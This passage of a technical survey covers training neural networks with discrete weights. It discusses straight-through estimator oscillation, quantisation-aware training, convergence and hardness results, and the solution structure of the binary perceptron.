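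The formula shows that oscillation adds error even with many weights or a tiny learning rate. In this model, the STE reduces the loss at first, but the loss then stops falling before it reaches that of the best discrete setting. In the example, rounding the target to the nearest level would give a squared error of only 0.49. Halving the gap between levels reduces the error from oscillation by roughly a factor of four.

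Also quantising the inputs slowed learning and raised the final error. With 3-bit inputs, the error sometimes went up and down before it settled.

### Walls around a low-loss region

Rounding the target works so well in these examples because their losses are simple quadratics. In real networks, rounding a trained model to very few bits (post-training quantisation, or PTQ) often ruins it, and further training with the quantiser in the loop (quantisation-aware training, or QAT) often repairs it. In *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, Li, Ma and Cui (2026) asked whether QAT helps only because it adds training, or because it measures slopes at the quantised weights.

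Suppose a weight must be a whole number, and its loss is zero between −0.7 and 0.7 and 5(|w| − 0.7)² outside that range. Full-precision training might end at 0.55, where the loss and slope are both zero, so more full-precision training would not move the weight. Rounding moves it to 1, where the curve is steep and the loss is 0.45.

The two-level scheme uses the slope at 1 instead, which is 3. At a learning rate of 0.01, the latent weight moves from 0.55 to 0.52 and then to 0.49, which rounds to 0. This allowed value lies inside the flat region, where the loss and slope are both zero, so the latent weight stays at 0.49 rather than oscillating.

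PTQ methods that use curvature can fail in the same way as plain rounding. GPTQ and similar methods use the curvature at the trained weights to estimate how much rounding will increase the loss. Inside a flat region the curvature is nearly zero, so they predict almost no increase even when rounding moves the weights out of the region. Li, Ma and Cui constructed a two-weight example in which an idealised method of this kind selects a point outside the region although there is a good one nearby. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if the loss rises steeply enough at the region's boundary.

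Their general result rests on these assumptions about the loss near the trained model:

- The trained weights lie near a path or surface of low loss, which they call a river. The loss changes very little within a distance R of it.
- Beyond that distance the loss rises outwards at no less than some minimum rate.
- Rounding moves the weights by a distance of at most ρ, which is small enough compared with R.
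- The slopes are bounded and the river bends only gently.

Suppose the trained weights lie inside the low-loss region but their rounded versions lie outside. Under the assumptions above, Li, Ma and Cui prove that the two-level scheme brings the rounded weights into the region after a finite number of steps, if the learning rate is small enough. The bound on the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate. While the rounded weights are outside, their slope has a component pointing back towards the river, which moves the latent weights inwards at each step. The theorem covers only the first entry and does not rule out a later step that takes the rounded weights out again.

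The assumption about rounding is restrictive. In the simplest version, where all directions count equally, R must be more than twice ρ. Rounding can then move the trained weights out of the region only if they already lie more than halfway from the river to the wall. The one-weight example above breaks the condition on R, since rounding can move the weight by 0.5, but the scheme still repairs it. So the assumptions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary, and real networks may recover without meeting them.

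### Equal training budgets

Li, Ma and Cui gave QAT and PTQ the same training budget to separate the effect of the quantiser from that of extra training. For two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, they started from full-precision networks trained for 180 passes through the data. They trained one copy for 20 more passes with QAT, and the other for 20 more passes in full precision before applying AdaRound, a PTQ method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. They ran every CIFAR-10 comparison five times. For DeiT-Tiny, an image Transformer with 5 million parameters, they ran QAT for 10 passes through ImageNet and used GPTQ for the rounding in the comparison.

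| Network and weight precision | QAT | More full-precision training, then PTQ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 87.92% | 84.51% |
| ResNet-20, 3 bits | 91.19% | 91.08% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 91.75% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56, 2 bits | 90.50% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-56, 3 bits | 92.80% | 93.04% |
| ResNet-56, 4 bits | 93.42% | 93.46% |
| DeiT-Tiny, 3 bits | 66.60% | 56.73% |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, QAT was clearly better at 2 bits and made almost no difference at 3 or 4. For ResNet-20 at 2 bits, AdaRound gave between 86 and 87 per cent before the extra full-precision training and slightly less after it. On DeiT-Tiny, QAT gained almost ten points at 3 bits, although the full-precision comparison was a single run. Extra full-precision training did not help there either, since GPTQ gave 56.78 per cent without it.

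A smaller experiment separates the two effects more clearly. Li, Ma and Cui trained a matrix of 500 numbers to reproduce a given matrix when multiplied by its own transpose. Full-precision training reduced the loss to practically zero, so there was no slope left for further full-precision training to follow. Rounding the numbers to a grid raised the loss to 0.750. The two-level scheme reduced it to 0.254 on the same grid.

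They also tested a language model with 213 million parameters and 4-bit weights. QAT lasted 3,000 steps, a twentieth of the length of the original training. It moved the weights a shorter distance than GPTQ did, in a direction about 92 degrees from GPTQ's. Partly reversing GPTQ's rounding would therefore not have produced the same weights. This was a single run, meant to examine the shape of the loss.

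These comparisons are good evidence that QAT has an effect at low precision that extra full-precision training does not. They are weaker evidence that walls around a low-loss region cause this effect. Plots of the loss between the full-precision and quantised models showed a flat region with steep sides, but only along a few directions in a space with millions of dimensions.

### Changing the substitute slope

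Many researchers have tried to improve the updates by replacing the constant slope of 1 with the slope of a curve that resembles the quantiser more closely. They reason that a large gap between the curve and the quantiser produces bad updates. *StableQAT* (2026), for example, attributes noisy gradients and unstable training at very low precision to this gap.

In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice of slope hardly matters for weights. They list fifteen custom slopes and prove that a large class of them trains a network in almost the same way as the plain STE. As in the memory view, a latent weight's position between two thresholds affects only how soon it crosses one of them. A custom slope changes how fast the weight moves, and a change of scale can undo that.

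For a custom slope s(v), the update is v ← v − η · g · s(v). Now measure the latent weight on a stretched scale M, on which distances near v grow by a factor of 1/s(v). A small step then changes M by

−η · g · s(v) / s(v) = −η · g

which is the plain STE update. The slope s(v) cancels, apart from an error proportional to η². With more than two levels, the stretched scale must also keep each threshold in place, which requires multiplying the learning rate by a constant.

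In the running example, take s(v) = 1/(1 + 2|v|), which slows the latent weight when it is far from zero. A start at −0.3 corresponds to −0.39 on the stretched scale. The custom slope from −0.3 and the plain STE from −0.39 both flip the weight after about 30 steps, and the weight then oscillates in both cases. Nagel and colleagues found the same in their own example, where slopes that multiply the gradient changed the size of the oscillations but could not stop them.

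No adjustment is necessary with the Adam optimiser, because it divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes, which cancels any factor that changes slowly.

Schoenbauer and colleagues tested the claim with 2-bit weights and a popular custom slope built from tanh curves. On handwritten digits, 98.3 per cent of the two networks' quantised weights were equal after the adjustments. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, only 68.9 per cent were equal. Changing the learning rate by just 1 per cent gave 75.6 per cent agreement, so large networks' weights easily diverge for other reasons too. The adjustments made little difference for ResNet50, as agreement without them was 67.5 per cent. The final accuracies support the claim better. They were 69.8 per cent for the STE and 68.8 for the custom slope with plain gradient descent, and 70.0 and 69.4 with Adam.

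This is compatible with the large differences that Yin and colleagues found between substitutes, because their slopes applied to activations. A custom slope for a weight changes only how fast that weight moves, while one for an activation changes how much each input contributes to the gradient of every earlier weight, so it can change the direction of the whole update. Schoenbauer and colleagues limit their proof to weights for this reason. The proof also requires a slope that is positive everywhere and depends only on the latent weight. It does not cover methods such as AdaSTE, where the correction also depends on the direction of the gradient, or the relaxations that change the forward pass.

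### Combining recent gradients

If changing the slope of each weight cannot prevent oscillation, a method could instead change how it combines slopes from different steps. Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, does this with a short memory. At each step the method:

1. Computes the usual STE gradient and smooths it with a moving average.
2. Stores it with the quantised weights at which training measured it, keeping only the last few such pairs.
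3. Finds the weighted average of the stored gradients that is as short as possible, with a penalty for gradients measured at very different quantised weights.
4. Requires the result to keep a minimum share of the current gradient's direction, then uses it to update the latent weights.

Gradients with opposite signs partly cancel, so the steps become shorter where the weights oscillate. In the running example, the slopes −1.3 and 0.7 would cancel completely without the penalty and the minimum share. With the settings Li used for image classification, but without the smoothing, each step shrinks to 15 per cent of its usual length. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and the weight is still at +1 for 65 per cent of the steps.

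Li proves that the latent weights approach a neighbourhood of the points where the loss is flat, but evaluates the loss at the latent weights, not the quantised ones. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the STE gradient can differ from the gradient at the latent weights. In the running example, that difference is about 1 when the latent weight is near zero. A neighbourhood of that width around 0.3 contains both negative and positive latent weights, so the result does not determine which discrete value the weight takes.

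The tests on CIFAR-10 used a small convolutional network:

| Weight precision | *Q-MINO* | Gradient descent with the STE | Adam with the STE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 76.63% | 80.53% | 83.79% |
| 4 bits | 75.06% | 80.49% | 83.32% |
| 2 bits | 74.55% | 68.76% | 76.09% |

Adam with the plain STE did better than *Q-MINO* at every precision. Li emphasises that *Q-MINO* lost only about two points between 8 and 2 bits, but it started from a lower accuracy. It also stores two extra numbers per weight for each remembered step, or eight for a memory of four steps. These results are no reason to prefer it to Adam, though it did beat ordinary gradient descent at 2 bits, where oscillation should matter most.

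### What would settle the question

For deep networks, the most direct test would be to measure the discrete model's loss just before and after each update, on the same large sample of data. Few discrete weights change in a single step, so experimenters could also undo the flips in groups and see which groups had lowered the loss. In a small network, they could flip each weight on its own and compare the actual change in loss with the change they would predict from the slope. They would need to repeat these tests throughout training, because the example and the linear model both improve at first and oscillate later.

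Researchers would need a different experiment to test Li, Ma and Cui's explanation. They could estimate the part of the gradient that points back towards the low-loss region, remove it from the updates and see whether QAT still repairs the model. They could also train the latent weights with random noise as large as the rounding errors. If that recovered as much accuracy as QAT, the benefit would come from finding a wider flat region, without needing to measure slopes at the quantised weights.

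A general proof would have to cover several layers of discrete weights without assuming a particular shape for the loss. It would also have to allow for individual steps that raise the loss, since these occur even when training a single weight. At most, one could expect a proof that the loss falls on average until the remaining weights are oscillating, with a limit on how much those oscillations can raise the loss.

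## What can be guaranteed about the minimum reached

Training can end at poor weights even if the updates lower the loss on average. The same can happen with gradient descent on real-valued weights, so the fair standard for discrete methods is what gradient descent can guarantee.

### What gradient descent guarantees

Suppose a loss f has a curvature of at most L in every direction. If g is the gradient at w, then for any step s

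f(w + s) ≤ f(w) + g · s + ½L|s|²

where |s| is the length of the step. The guarantee follows in three lines:

1. At a learning rate of 1/L, the step is s = −g/L, and the loss falls by at least |g|²/(2L).
2. The loss cannot fall by more than f₀ − f* in total, where f₀ is the starting loss and f* the lowest possible loss. The squared gradients of the first T steps therefore add up to at most 2L(f₀ − f*).
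3. The smallest of T numbers is no larger than their average, so

smallest |g|² ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T

In the one-weight example with a real-valued weight that starts at −1, L is 1 and f₀ is 0.845, so the limit is 1.69/T.

Training therefore reaches a nearly flat point, but the loss there may still be high. Li and colleagues give the example of a loss function with one weight and three valleys, with minimum losses of 2, 0.75 and 0.19. If gradient descent starts in the first valley and takes small steps, it ends at a loss of 2.

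Real networks meet the assumptions only roughly. Many activation functions have kinks, where the curvature is unbounded, and gradients computed on samples of the data are noisy. The noise adds a term proportional to the learning rate to the bound, so lowering the rate reduces that term.

Even this guarantee is impossible for discrete weights, because there may be no flat point among the allowed values. In the running example, the slope is −1.3 at −1 and 0.7 at +1, so neither value is flat. A natural replacement for a flat point is a setting of the weights that no single flip improves. A procedure that flips a weight only after checking that the loss falls must eventually reach such a setting, because it never returns to an earlier one and the number of settings is finite. But each check requires a forward pass over the data, the number of flips can grow exponentially with the number of weights,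 and the final setting can still be poor.

### Very wide networks

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that gradient descent from random starting weights almost always brings the training loss of very wide real-valued networks to zero. The proofs require a width that grows as a high power of the number of training examples, clearly different inputs, and a small learning rate. Each weight in such a network only has to move a tiny distance, over which the output changes almost linearly with the weights. This makes the loss nearly convex. Networks used in practice are much narrower, and their weights move further.

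The argument does not carry over to discrete weights, which cannot move a tiny distance. With discrete weights, extra width may not even make a perfect fit possible. With real weights, a two-layer network with at least as many hidden units as training examples can always fit them exactly, provided identical inputs have identical labels, as Froese and Hertrich (2024) note in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*. Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, points out that this fails for discrete weights. For example, if every weight is −1 or +1 and every input is a whole number, a network of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) can output only whole numbers, so it cannot output 0.3, however wide it is.

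The nearest discrete counterpart is a result by Jeong, Xin and Yin for a two-layer network with binary weights and activations. According to Ying (2026) in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, they worked out how many training examples the STE needs to converge to the right binary weights. Their result requires Gaussian inputs and labels produced by a hidden binary network. The requirement on the labels ensures that a good binary solution exists, which nobody knows in advance for real data.

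### Hard cases for real-valued weights

Whether any algorithm can find the best weights quickly is a question in complexity theory, where "quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible.

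Training is already NP-hard for real-valued weights. Froese and Hertrich proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs. They started from an NP-hard logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that each given group of three contains exactly one true variable. They then placed data points on a plane so that a network could fit them only by forming raised strips, each made from four ReLU units. Each strip can run at only a few angles, and the choice of angle represents a choice in the puzzle. So training can involve choosing among separate alternatives even when every weight is continuous.

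The proof is about whether the network can reach an error of exactly zero. An algorithm that always came within, say, a factor of ten of the lowest loss would also settle that question, since ten times zero is zero. The result therefore also rules out fast algorithms with that kind of guarantee. It does not apply to networks with at least as many hidden units as examples.

*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) shows that exact training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of such problems, ∃ℝ, contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Unlike discrete weights, the real weights that solve a training problem may be irrational, in which case one can neither write them down exactly nor find them by trying every possibility.

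Abrahamsen and colleagues chose an unusual network with some connections missing, and they required an exact optimum and exact arithmetic. They call their result an indication of practical difficulty, not an ultimate truth. Froese and Hertrich cite a later proof for fully connected networks with two inputs and two outputs, but that proof still concerns exact optimisation.

### What discreteness adds

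A single neuron can have an exact solution with real weights but none with binary weights. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and it must output 1 for each of the inputs (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). This gives three linear equations, which real weights solve when each weight is ½. If each weight must be 0 or 1, there is no solution, because adding the equations shows that twice the sum of the weights must equal 3, and twice a whole number is always even.

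With more inputs, deciding whether a 0-or-1 solution exists is NP-hard. Doron-Arad proved this using the exact cover problem, which asks whether K sets can be chosen from a given collection so that every element belongs to exactly one of them. Each set becomes a weight, which is 1 if the set is chosen. Each element becomes a training example whose inputs are 1 for the sets that contain it and 0 for the others, and whose required output is 1. One more example has every input equal to 1 and a required output of K. The neuron fits all the examples if and only if the chosen sets solve the problem. With real weights, ordinary methods for linear equations fit the same examples in polynomial time whenever a fit exists.

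The same contrast holds for a neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. A sum of whole numbers equals 1 exactly when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, so we can replace each equation with two classification examples, using an extra constant input to supply the thresholds. Linear programming, a standard method for linear inequalities, can find real weights that separate the classes, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. If no real weights separate them, no binary weights do either. In every hard case, therefore, real weights separate the data perfectly, and the difficulty comes entirely from restricting the weights to two values.

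The contrast is this clear only when an exact fit exists. Froese and Hertrich note that finding real weights for a single ReLU is easy in that case, but that minimising its error is NP-hard in general.

### Small and deep discrete networks

Limiting the number of examples doesn't make discrete training easy either. Doron-Arad considers a two-layer network with one input number, one training example and as many hidden neurons as needed. Suppose the network has four weights, which can be 0 or 3, 0 or 5, 0 or 8, and 0 or 14, and the output must be 17. The solution is to keep 3 and 14 and set the other two weights to 0. Real weights could produce 17 immediately, but choosing which of the given numbers to keep is in general the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

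This case is hard only if the numbers are very large. Doron-Arad gives an algorithm for two-layer networks with one output whose running time depends on Mⁿ, where M is the largest number the network can compute and n is the number of examples, so it is manageable for one or two examples but impractical for a real data set. For small numbers and a network of width k, Doron-Arad proves, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that the exponent in the running time must grow almost in proportion to k.

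Doron-Arad shows that the training problem for deep discrete networks is probably not even in NP, although every weight is −1, 0 or +1. The proof relies on the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, and on a specialised conjecture about polynomials.

The proof of this result allows each weight only one value, so the difficulty lies in computing the network's output rather than in choosing weights. Special activation functions let neurons multiply numbers, so a deep network can square a number repeatedly. Starting from 2, forty squarings produce a number with about 330 billion digits, which is too long to check quickly. A practical network uses numbers of fixed length, so one forward pass per example is enough to check a proposed set of weights, and the problem is in NP.

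All these results concern the worst case. Doron-Arad notes that in practice nobody chooses the allowed values to make training difficult, so the results have no direct implication for practical quantisation. An NP-hard problem can also be easy on typical data, as work on binary neurons with random patterns has found.

### Convergence to a neighbourhood

A more practical kind of theorem follows a particular training method and limits how far it ends from the optimum. Li and colleagues proved such limits for stochastic rounding and for *BinaryConnect*, the two-level scheme. Their proofs assume that the loss is convex and that the gradients have a typical length of at most G. The excess loss then has a part that shrinks as training continues and a part that remains:

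| Method | Type of loss | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rounding | convex | ½ · √d · Δ · G |
| *BinaryConnect* | convex | √d · Δ · L · D |
| *BinaryConnect* | strongly convex | ½ · √d · Δ · L₂ · D |

Here d is the number of weights, Δ is the gap between allowed values, D is the width of the region in which the weights can lie, and L₂ is an upper limit on how fast the curvature can change. "Strongly convex" means the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

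Every limit is proportional to the gap, so a finer grid gives a better guarantee. On a binary grid, the limit can be too large to rule out any setting. In the running example, Δ is 2 and G is 1.3, so the limit for stochastic rounding is 1.3, but even the worse setting has a loss of only 0.845.

These limits also apply to the average of the weights over training, which is usually not an allowed value. Under noise-free stochastic rounding, the average weight in the example is 0.3, where the loss is zero, but the loss at the weights the model actually uses averages 0.455. For *BinaryConnect*, the limits apply to the latent weights, and Li and colleagues say they cannot prove a limit on the error of the binary weights.

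In the running example, the advantage that the last row of the table gives *BinaryConnect* depends on random rounding. The curvature of a quadratic loss is constant, so L₂ is zero, and Li and colleagues state that the latent weights should then converge to the exact optimum under both random and deterministic rounding. This holds in the example if the quantiser draws the binary weight at random, because the rounding errors average to zero. With deterministic rounding, the latent weight settles near zero instead of 0.3, which leaves an excess loss of 0.045.

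Neural network losses are not convex, and the convex theorems do not explain how differently *BinaryConnect* and stochastic rounding behave in practice. For an 18-layer ImageNet classifier with binary weights, Li and colleagues measured a test error of 52.1 per cent with *BinaryConnect* and 88.9 per cent with stochastic rounding.

Their loss with three valleys shows the difference better. They ran each method for a million steps on a grid with a spacing of 0.5. As they lowered the learning rate from 1 to 0.001, *BinaryConnect* stopped wandering across the valleys and stayed close to a minimum. With stochastic rounding, the weights became only slightly more concentrated and then remained widely spread. This fits their theorem that stochastic rounding never settles on the good settings as the learning rate shrinks. The theorem does not require convexity, so it applies more readily to real networks.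 However, it only shows that stochastic rounding fails, and gives no guarantee for the two-level scheme.

### A floor that the learning rate cannot lower

Wilson and colleagues drop convexity and use the same argument as the three-line proof above. Each weight changes by a random whole number, and the average update must point at least partly down the slope. They show that the average squared gradient falls to at most

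L · M/μ

where M measures the randomness of the updates and μ how well they follow the gradient. If M is zero and μ is 1, the bound becomes the ordinary one for gradient descent.

The learning rate does not appear in this limit. With real weights, halving the learning rate halves each step and so quarters its squared length, which determines the harm done by noise. A whole-number step cannot be shorter than 1, so halving the rate only makes steps half as frequent. The average squared length and the average progress then both halve, and the balance between them does not change.

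For stochastic rounding in the running example, with a spacing of 2, the limit on the long-run average of the squared slope is 2.6. The true average is 0.91. Even a weight that stayed at +1 forever would have a squared slope of 0.49, so the average cannot reach zero.

For networks the limit is far too loose to be useful. Wilson and colleagues estimate it at 1.4 million for a digit classifier with 100 hidden units, using a value of 17 for L. But their proof also uses L as a limit on the length of the gradient, so the squared gradient already cannot exceed 17², or 289. The method did much better in their experiments than the theory would suggest, losing only 0.5 to 1 per cent in accuracy on handwritten digits compared with ordinary gradient descent.

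Rounding does not always leave a permanent error. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, studied a linear model that keeps its weights exact but randomly rounds the features it computes with. The error of the averaged weights can approach zero at a fixed low precision if the width and the training time grow together. They also proved matching lower bounds, so the error falls at the rate their formulas give. The model is much simpler than a real network, with Gaussian inputs and a fixed random first layer, but in it low-precision arithmetic leaves less lasting error than a coarse grid for the weights does in the theorems above.

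### Final loss and reconstruction error

The theorem in *QUASAR* comes closer to what users want, because it limits the loss of the final quantised model. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, measure the distance between the discrete weights w and the latent weights v of the two-level scheme by the reconstruction error

S = Σ h · (w − v)²

where h is a running average of each weight's squared slope. Errors in weights that strongly affect the loss therefore count for more.

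Once training has run long enough for the starting point not to matter, and leaving out a noise term that shrinks with the learning rate, the bound is

final loss − f* ≤ (L · C/μ²) · S_average + (C/μ) · S_final

S_average is the average reconstruction error over training, with later steps counting more, and S_final is the error at the end. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, with a curvature of at most L.
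- The gradient noise averages to zero and is limited in size.
- The squared difference between the gradients at w and v is at most C · S.
- The squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss over f* at every point.

The last assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, makes every flat point a global minimum. The main weakness of the gradient-descent guarantee is that a flat point may have a high loss, and this condition rules that out by assumption. Also, f* is the lowest loss that real-valued weights can reach, so the bound does not compare the result with the best discrete setting.

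The running example satisfies all four assumptions, with L, C, μ and h equal to 1. The latent weight hovers near zero, so S is about 1 and the limit on the final loss is about 2. Both settings have losses well below that limit, so the theorem doesn't determine which one training will end at.

Counathe and colleagues use the bound to justify a change to the quantiser. At each step, their method tries 15 ranges for the allowed values of each group of weights, fits the best scale and offset for each range, and keeps the range with the lowest reconstruction error. This adds 1.4 per cent to the training time. On two language models with 2-bit weights, the predictions differed from the original model's by about 30 per cent less than with the best alternative.

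They also tested the theory on language models. A related bound, on the average squared gradient, does not need the last assumption. In a 2-bit run with plain gradient descent, it was within 3.1 times the measured value, far tighter than the other bounds for networks, and the reconstruction error was its largest term. When they limited the choice of ranges, both the reconstruction error and the final loss rose, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

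The evidence for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is weaker. The squared gradient was roughly proportional to the excess loss, but only along the paths the training runs took, and with the excess measured from the lowest loss on each path instead of from f*. In addition, the theorem is for plain gradient descent, while most of the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam. In a separate 2-bit test with plain gradient descent, the method still beat standard training.

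### Performance on new data

A low training loss is useful only if the model also generalises, meaning that it works on new data. Ying proved a generalisation bound for the STE in a two-layer classifier with binary activations. The first layer has real-valued weights that all start at zero, and the output layer has fixed weights of equal magnitude, some positive and some negative.

With this start, the weights of every hidden unit remain equal to u or −u, where u is one list of numbers shared by all the units. If the network is wide enough, the STE changes u only when the network misclassifies an example or the example lies exactly on the decision boundary. Training is then identical to the perceptron rule, the classical method for training a single neuron.

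Suppose some list of weights of length 1 separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ, and no input is longer than R. After m updates at a learning rate η:

1. Each update moves u by at least ηγ in the direction of the separating weights, so u has a length of at least ηγm.
2. Each update adds at most η²R² to the squared length of u, because it happens only when u does not already classify the example correctly. The length is therefore at most ηR√m.
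3. Both can hold only if m is at most R²/γ².

The total number of mistakes is therefore limited, however many examples there are. After one pass through n examples, a version of the network picked at random from that pass has an expected error on new data of at most R²/(γ²n). If R is 1, γ is 0.1 and n is 10,000, this limit is 1 per cent. For a majority vote over all the versions, the expected error is at most 2 per cent. The theorem gives no limit for the final version, which is the one people normally keep.

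Unlike Yin and colleagues' proof that the STE can point downhill, this result does not require Gaussian inputs. But the network it covers can only separate classes with a flat boundary, as a single neuron can. Practical networks also differ from it in that they start from random weights and train their output layers. The bound does not apply to networks with discrete weights, because the trained weights in this network are real-valued.

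## What the binary perceptron shows about finding solutions

When a discrete network trains badly, it is usually impossible to tell whether the algorithm missed a good setting of the weights or none exists. The binary perceptron is an exception. It is a single neuron with weights of −1 or +1, and Baldassi and colleagues designed their 2007 integer learning rule for it. Researchers know how many random patterns such a neuron can classify, so they can compare the number an algorithm learns with that limit.

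### The model and its capacity

The neuron has N weights and must classify P patterns, each with N random inputs and a random label. As before, we can flip the signs of a pattern's inputs when its label is negative, so the total w · ξ should always be positive. A solution is a setting of the weights that gives a positive total for every pattern. The constraint density α is P/N, the number of patterns per weight.

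The three-weight example used earlier for message passing has two patterns, so α is 2/3, and two of its eight settings are solutions.

Every pattern rules out half of all settings, so the average number of solutions over many random sets of patterns is

2^N / 2^P = 2^(N(1 − α))

This average stays above one until α reaches 1, but it is misleading because a few unusually easy sets of patterns account for most of it. A typical set stops having solutions at a density of about 0.833. Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989 with the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. Proving it took more than thirty years. Ding and Sun showed that solutions exist below the predicted value, and Huang showed that none exist above it, but both arguments relied on numerical conditions that others had to verify. Jo and Lee (2026) report in *The Exact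 Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* that a computer-assisted proof has verified the last of these conditions and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Real-valued weights can fit up to 2 patterns per weight, so restricting them to two values costs more than half the capacity.

### Almost every solution is isolated

In the three-weight example, flipping any one weight of either solution makes the perceptron misclassify one of the patterns. In a large binary perceptron, almost every solution is much more isolated, because the nearest other solution differs from it in a number of weights proportional to N. Huang and Kabashima reached this conclusion for every constraint density in 2014, using the replica method. According to *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023), the nearest other solution differs in about 22 per cent of the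 weights when the density reaches the capacity.

A rough calculation shows why solutions are so far apart. Take 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns whose inputs follow a bell curve, and treat the patterns as random except that one known solution classifies them all correctly. Flipping ten of its weights misclassifies any given pattern with a probability of about 2 per cent. The changed weights therefore classify all 5,000 patterns correctly with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose the ten weights, so the expected number of solutions that differ from the known one in exactly ten weights is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The expected number stays below one until more than 20 weights differ.

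The probability that flipping k of the N weights makes the perceptron misclassify a given pattern grows like √(k/N). When k is a small enough fraction of N, this increase outweighs the growing number of ways to choose k weights.

A rigorous proof is difficult because the number of solutions varies enormously from one set of patterns to another. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, avoided having to control this variation by first making the number of patterns random. They proved that at every positive density, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions have no other solution within some fixed fraction of N flips. Earlier proofs covered only the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant in which each total must lie between −κ√N and +κ√N for some limit κ. This variant is easier to analyse because reversing every weight of a solution gives another solution.

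Nothing guides a search toward an isolated solution, because even the settings next to it make errors. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares the landscape to a golf course and notes that standard Monte Carlo searches, which accept or reject random changes, get stuck. Yet *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015) reports that the simple hidden-integer rule finds solutions up to a density of about 0.69, and belief propagation with reinforcement up to about 0.74.

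### Rare regions full of solutions

In 2015 Baldassi, Ingrosso and others proposed an explanation: a tiny minority of solutions lie close together in dense regions, and the algorithms find those. To look for such regions, they defined the local entropy of a setting w at distance d as

S(w, d) = (1/N) · ln(number of solutions that differ from w in dN weights)

Solutions at distance d from a given setting of the weights are those that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights. The natural log of their number, divided by the total number of weights, cannot exceed −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d), the value it would have if every setting at that distance were a solution. With 10,000 weights and d = 0.01, this maximum corresponds to about 10²⁴² settings. An isolated solution has no other solutions at any small distance from it.

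Dense regions have little effect on an ordinary average over solutions because isolated solutions vastly outnumber the others. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues therefore gave each setting a statistical weight of exp(y · N · S(w, d)), which is the number of nearby solutions raised to the power y. When y is large, settings with many solutions around them dominate the average. Their calculation showed that such settings exist, and that near the centre of a dense region almost every setting is a solution.

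Solutions that classify the patterns with a margin show how this is possible. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 weights every total is at least 10 instead of just positive. Flipping one weight changes each pattern's total by twice the input at that weight, so the flip can only cause an error on a pattern where that input has a size above 5. Less than one input in a million is that large, so more than 99 per cent of single flips lead to another solution. By a similar rough calculation, about one in a thousand of the settings ten flips away is a solution, which gives more than 10³⁰ solutions at that distance.

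Solutions with a large margin, meaning a large minimum total, are exponentially rarer than ordinary ones. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* describes them as surrounded by solutions with smaller margins, which are themselves surrounded by solutions with still smaller margins.

As the constraint density rises, the dense regions shrink and eventually break into separate pieces. This break-up is called the local entropy transition, and a calculation based on the solutions with the largest margin places it at a density of about 0.729. Belief propagation with reinforcement works up to about 0.74, so 0.729 cannot be a strict limit on algorithms. Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, cites estimates of 0.77 to 0.78 for the break-up and says the best algorithms reach 0.75 to 0.77. These later figures are consistent with the idea that algorithms stop working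 when the dense regions break up.

### Gradient descent on the probabilities

In 2017 Baldassi and colleagues tested whether plain gradient descent could find the dense regions if it trained probabilities instead of weights. Each weight wᵢ is a random draw with mean mᵢ, and a bell curve with the matching mean and variance stands in for the total of a pattern ξ, as in the method of Shayer and colleagues. The experiment maximised the sum, over all patterns, of the logarithm of the probability that the total is positive:

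L(m) = Σ log H(−Σ mᵢξᵢ / √(Σ (1 − mᵢ²)ξᵢ²))

H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. The outer sum runs over patterns and the inner sums over weights. For example, if there are 10,001 weights with means of size 0.9 and the inputs are ±1, the standard deviation of a total is about 44. A pattern with a mean total of 50 is then classified correctly in 87 per cent of draws.

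The means start as small random numbers of size about 1/√N, and each step uses all the patterns:

mᵢ ← clip(mᵢ + η · ∂L/∂mᵢ, −1, +1)

The sign is positive because the method maximises L. At any point, rounding each mᵢ to its sign gives a definite setting that can be checked against the patterns.

With 10,001 weights and a density of 0.55, the error of the rounded setting, averaged over 100 sets of patterns, fell steadily to zero. The average of mᵢ² rose towards 1, so the distribution narrowed to a single setting without the schedule that relaxation methods need. Baldassi and colleagues then varied the density, using 1,000 sets of patterns for neurons with 1,001 weights and 100 sets for neurons with 10,001. Gradient descent found solutions up to a density of about 0.63. Just above that, it no longer fitted every pattern, but the error stayed low. The paper gives a range of 0.6 to 0.74 for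 message-passing methods, which are more elaborate and need more tuning.

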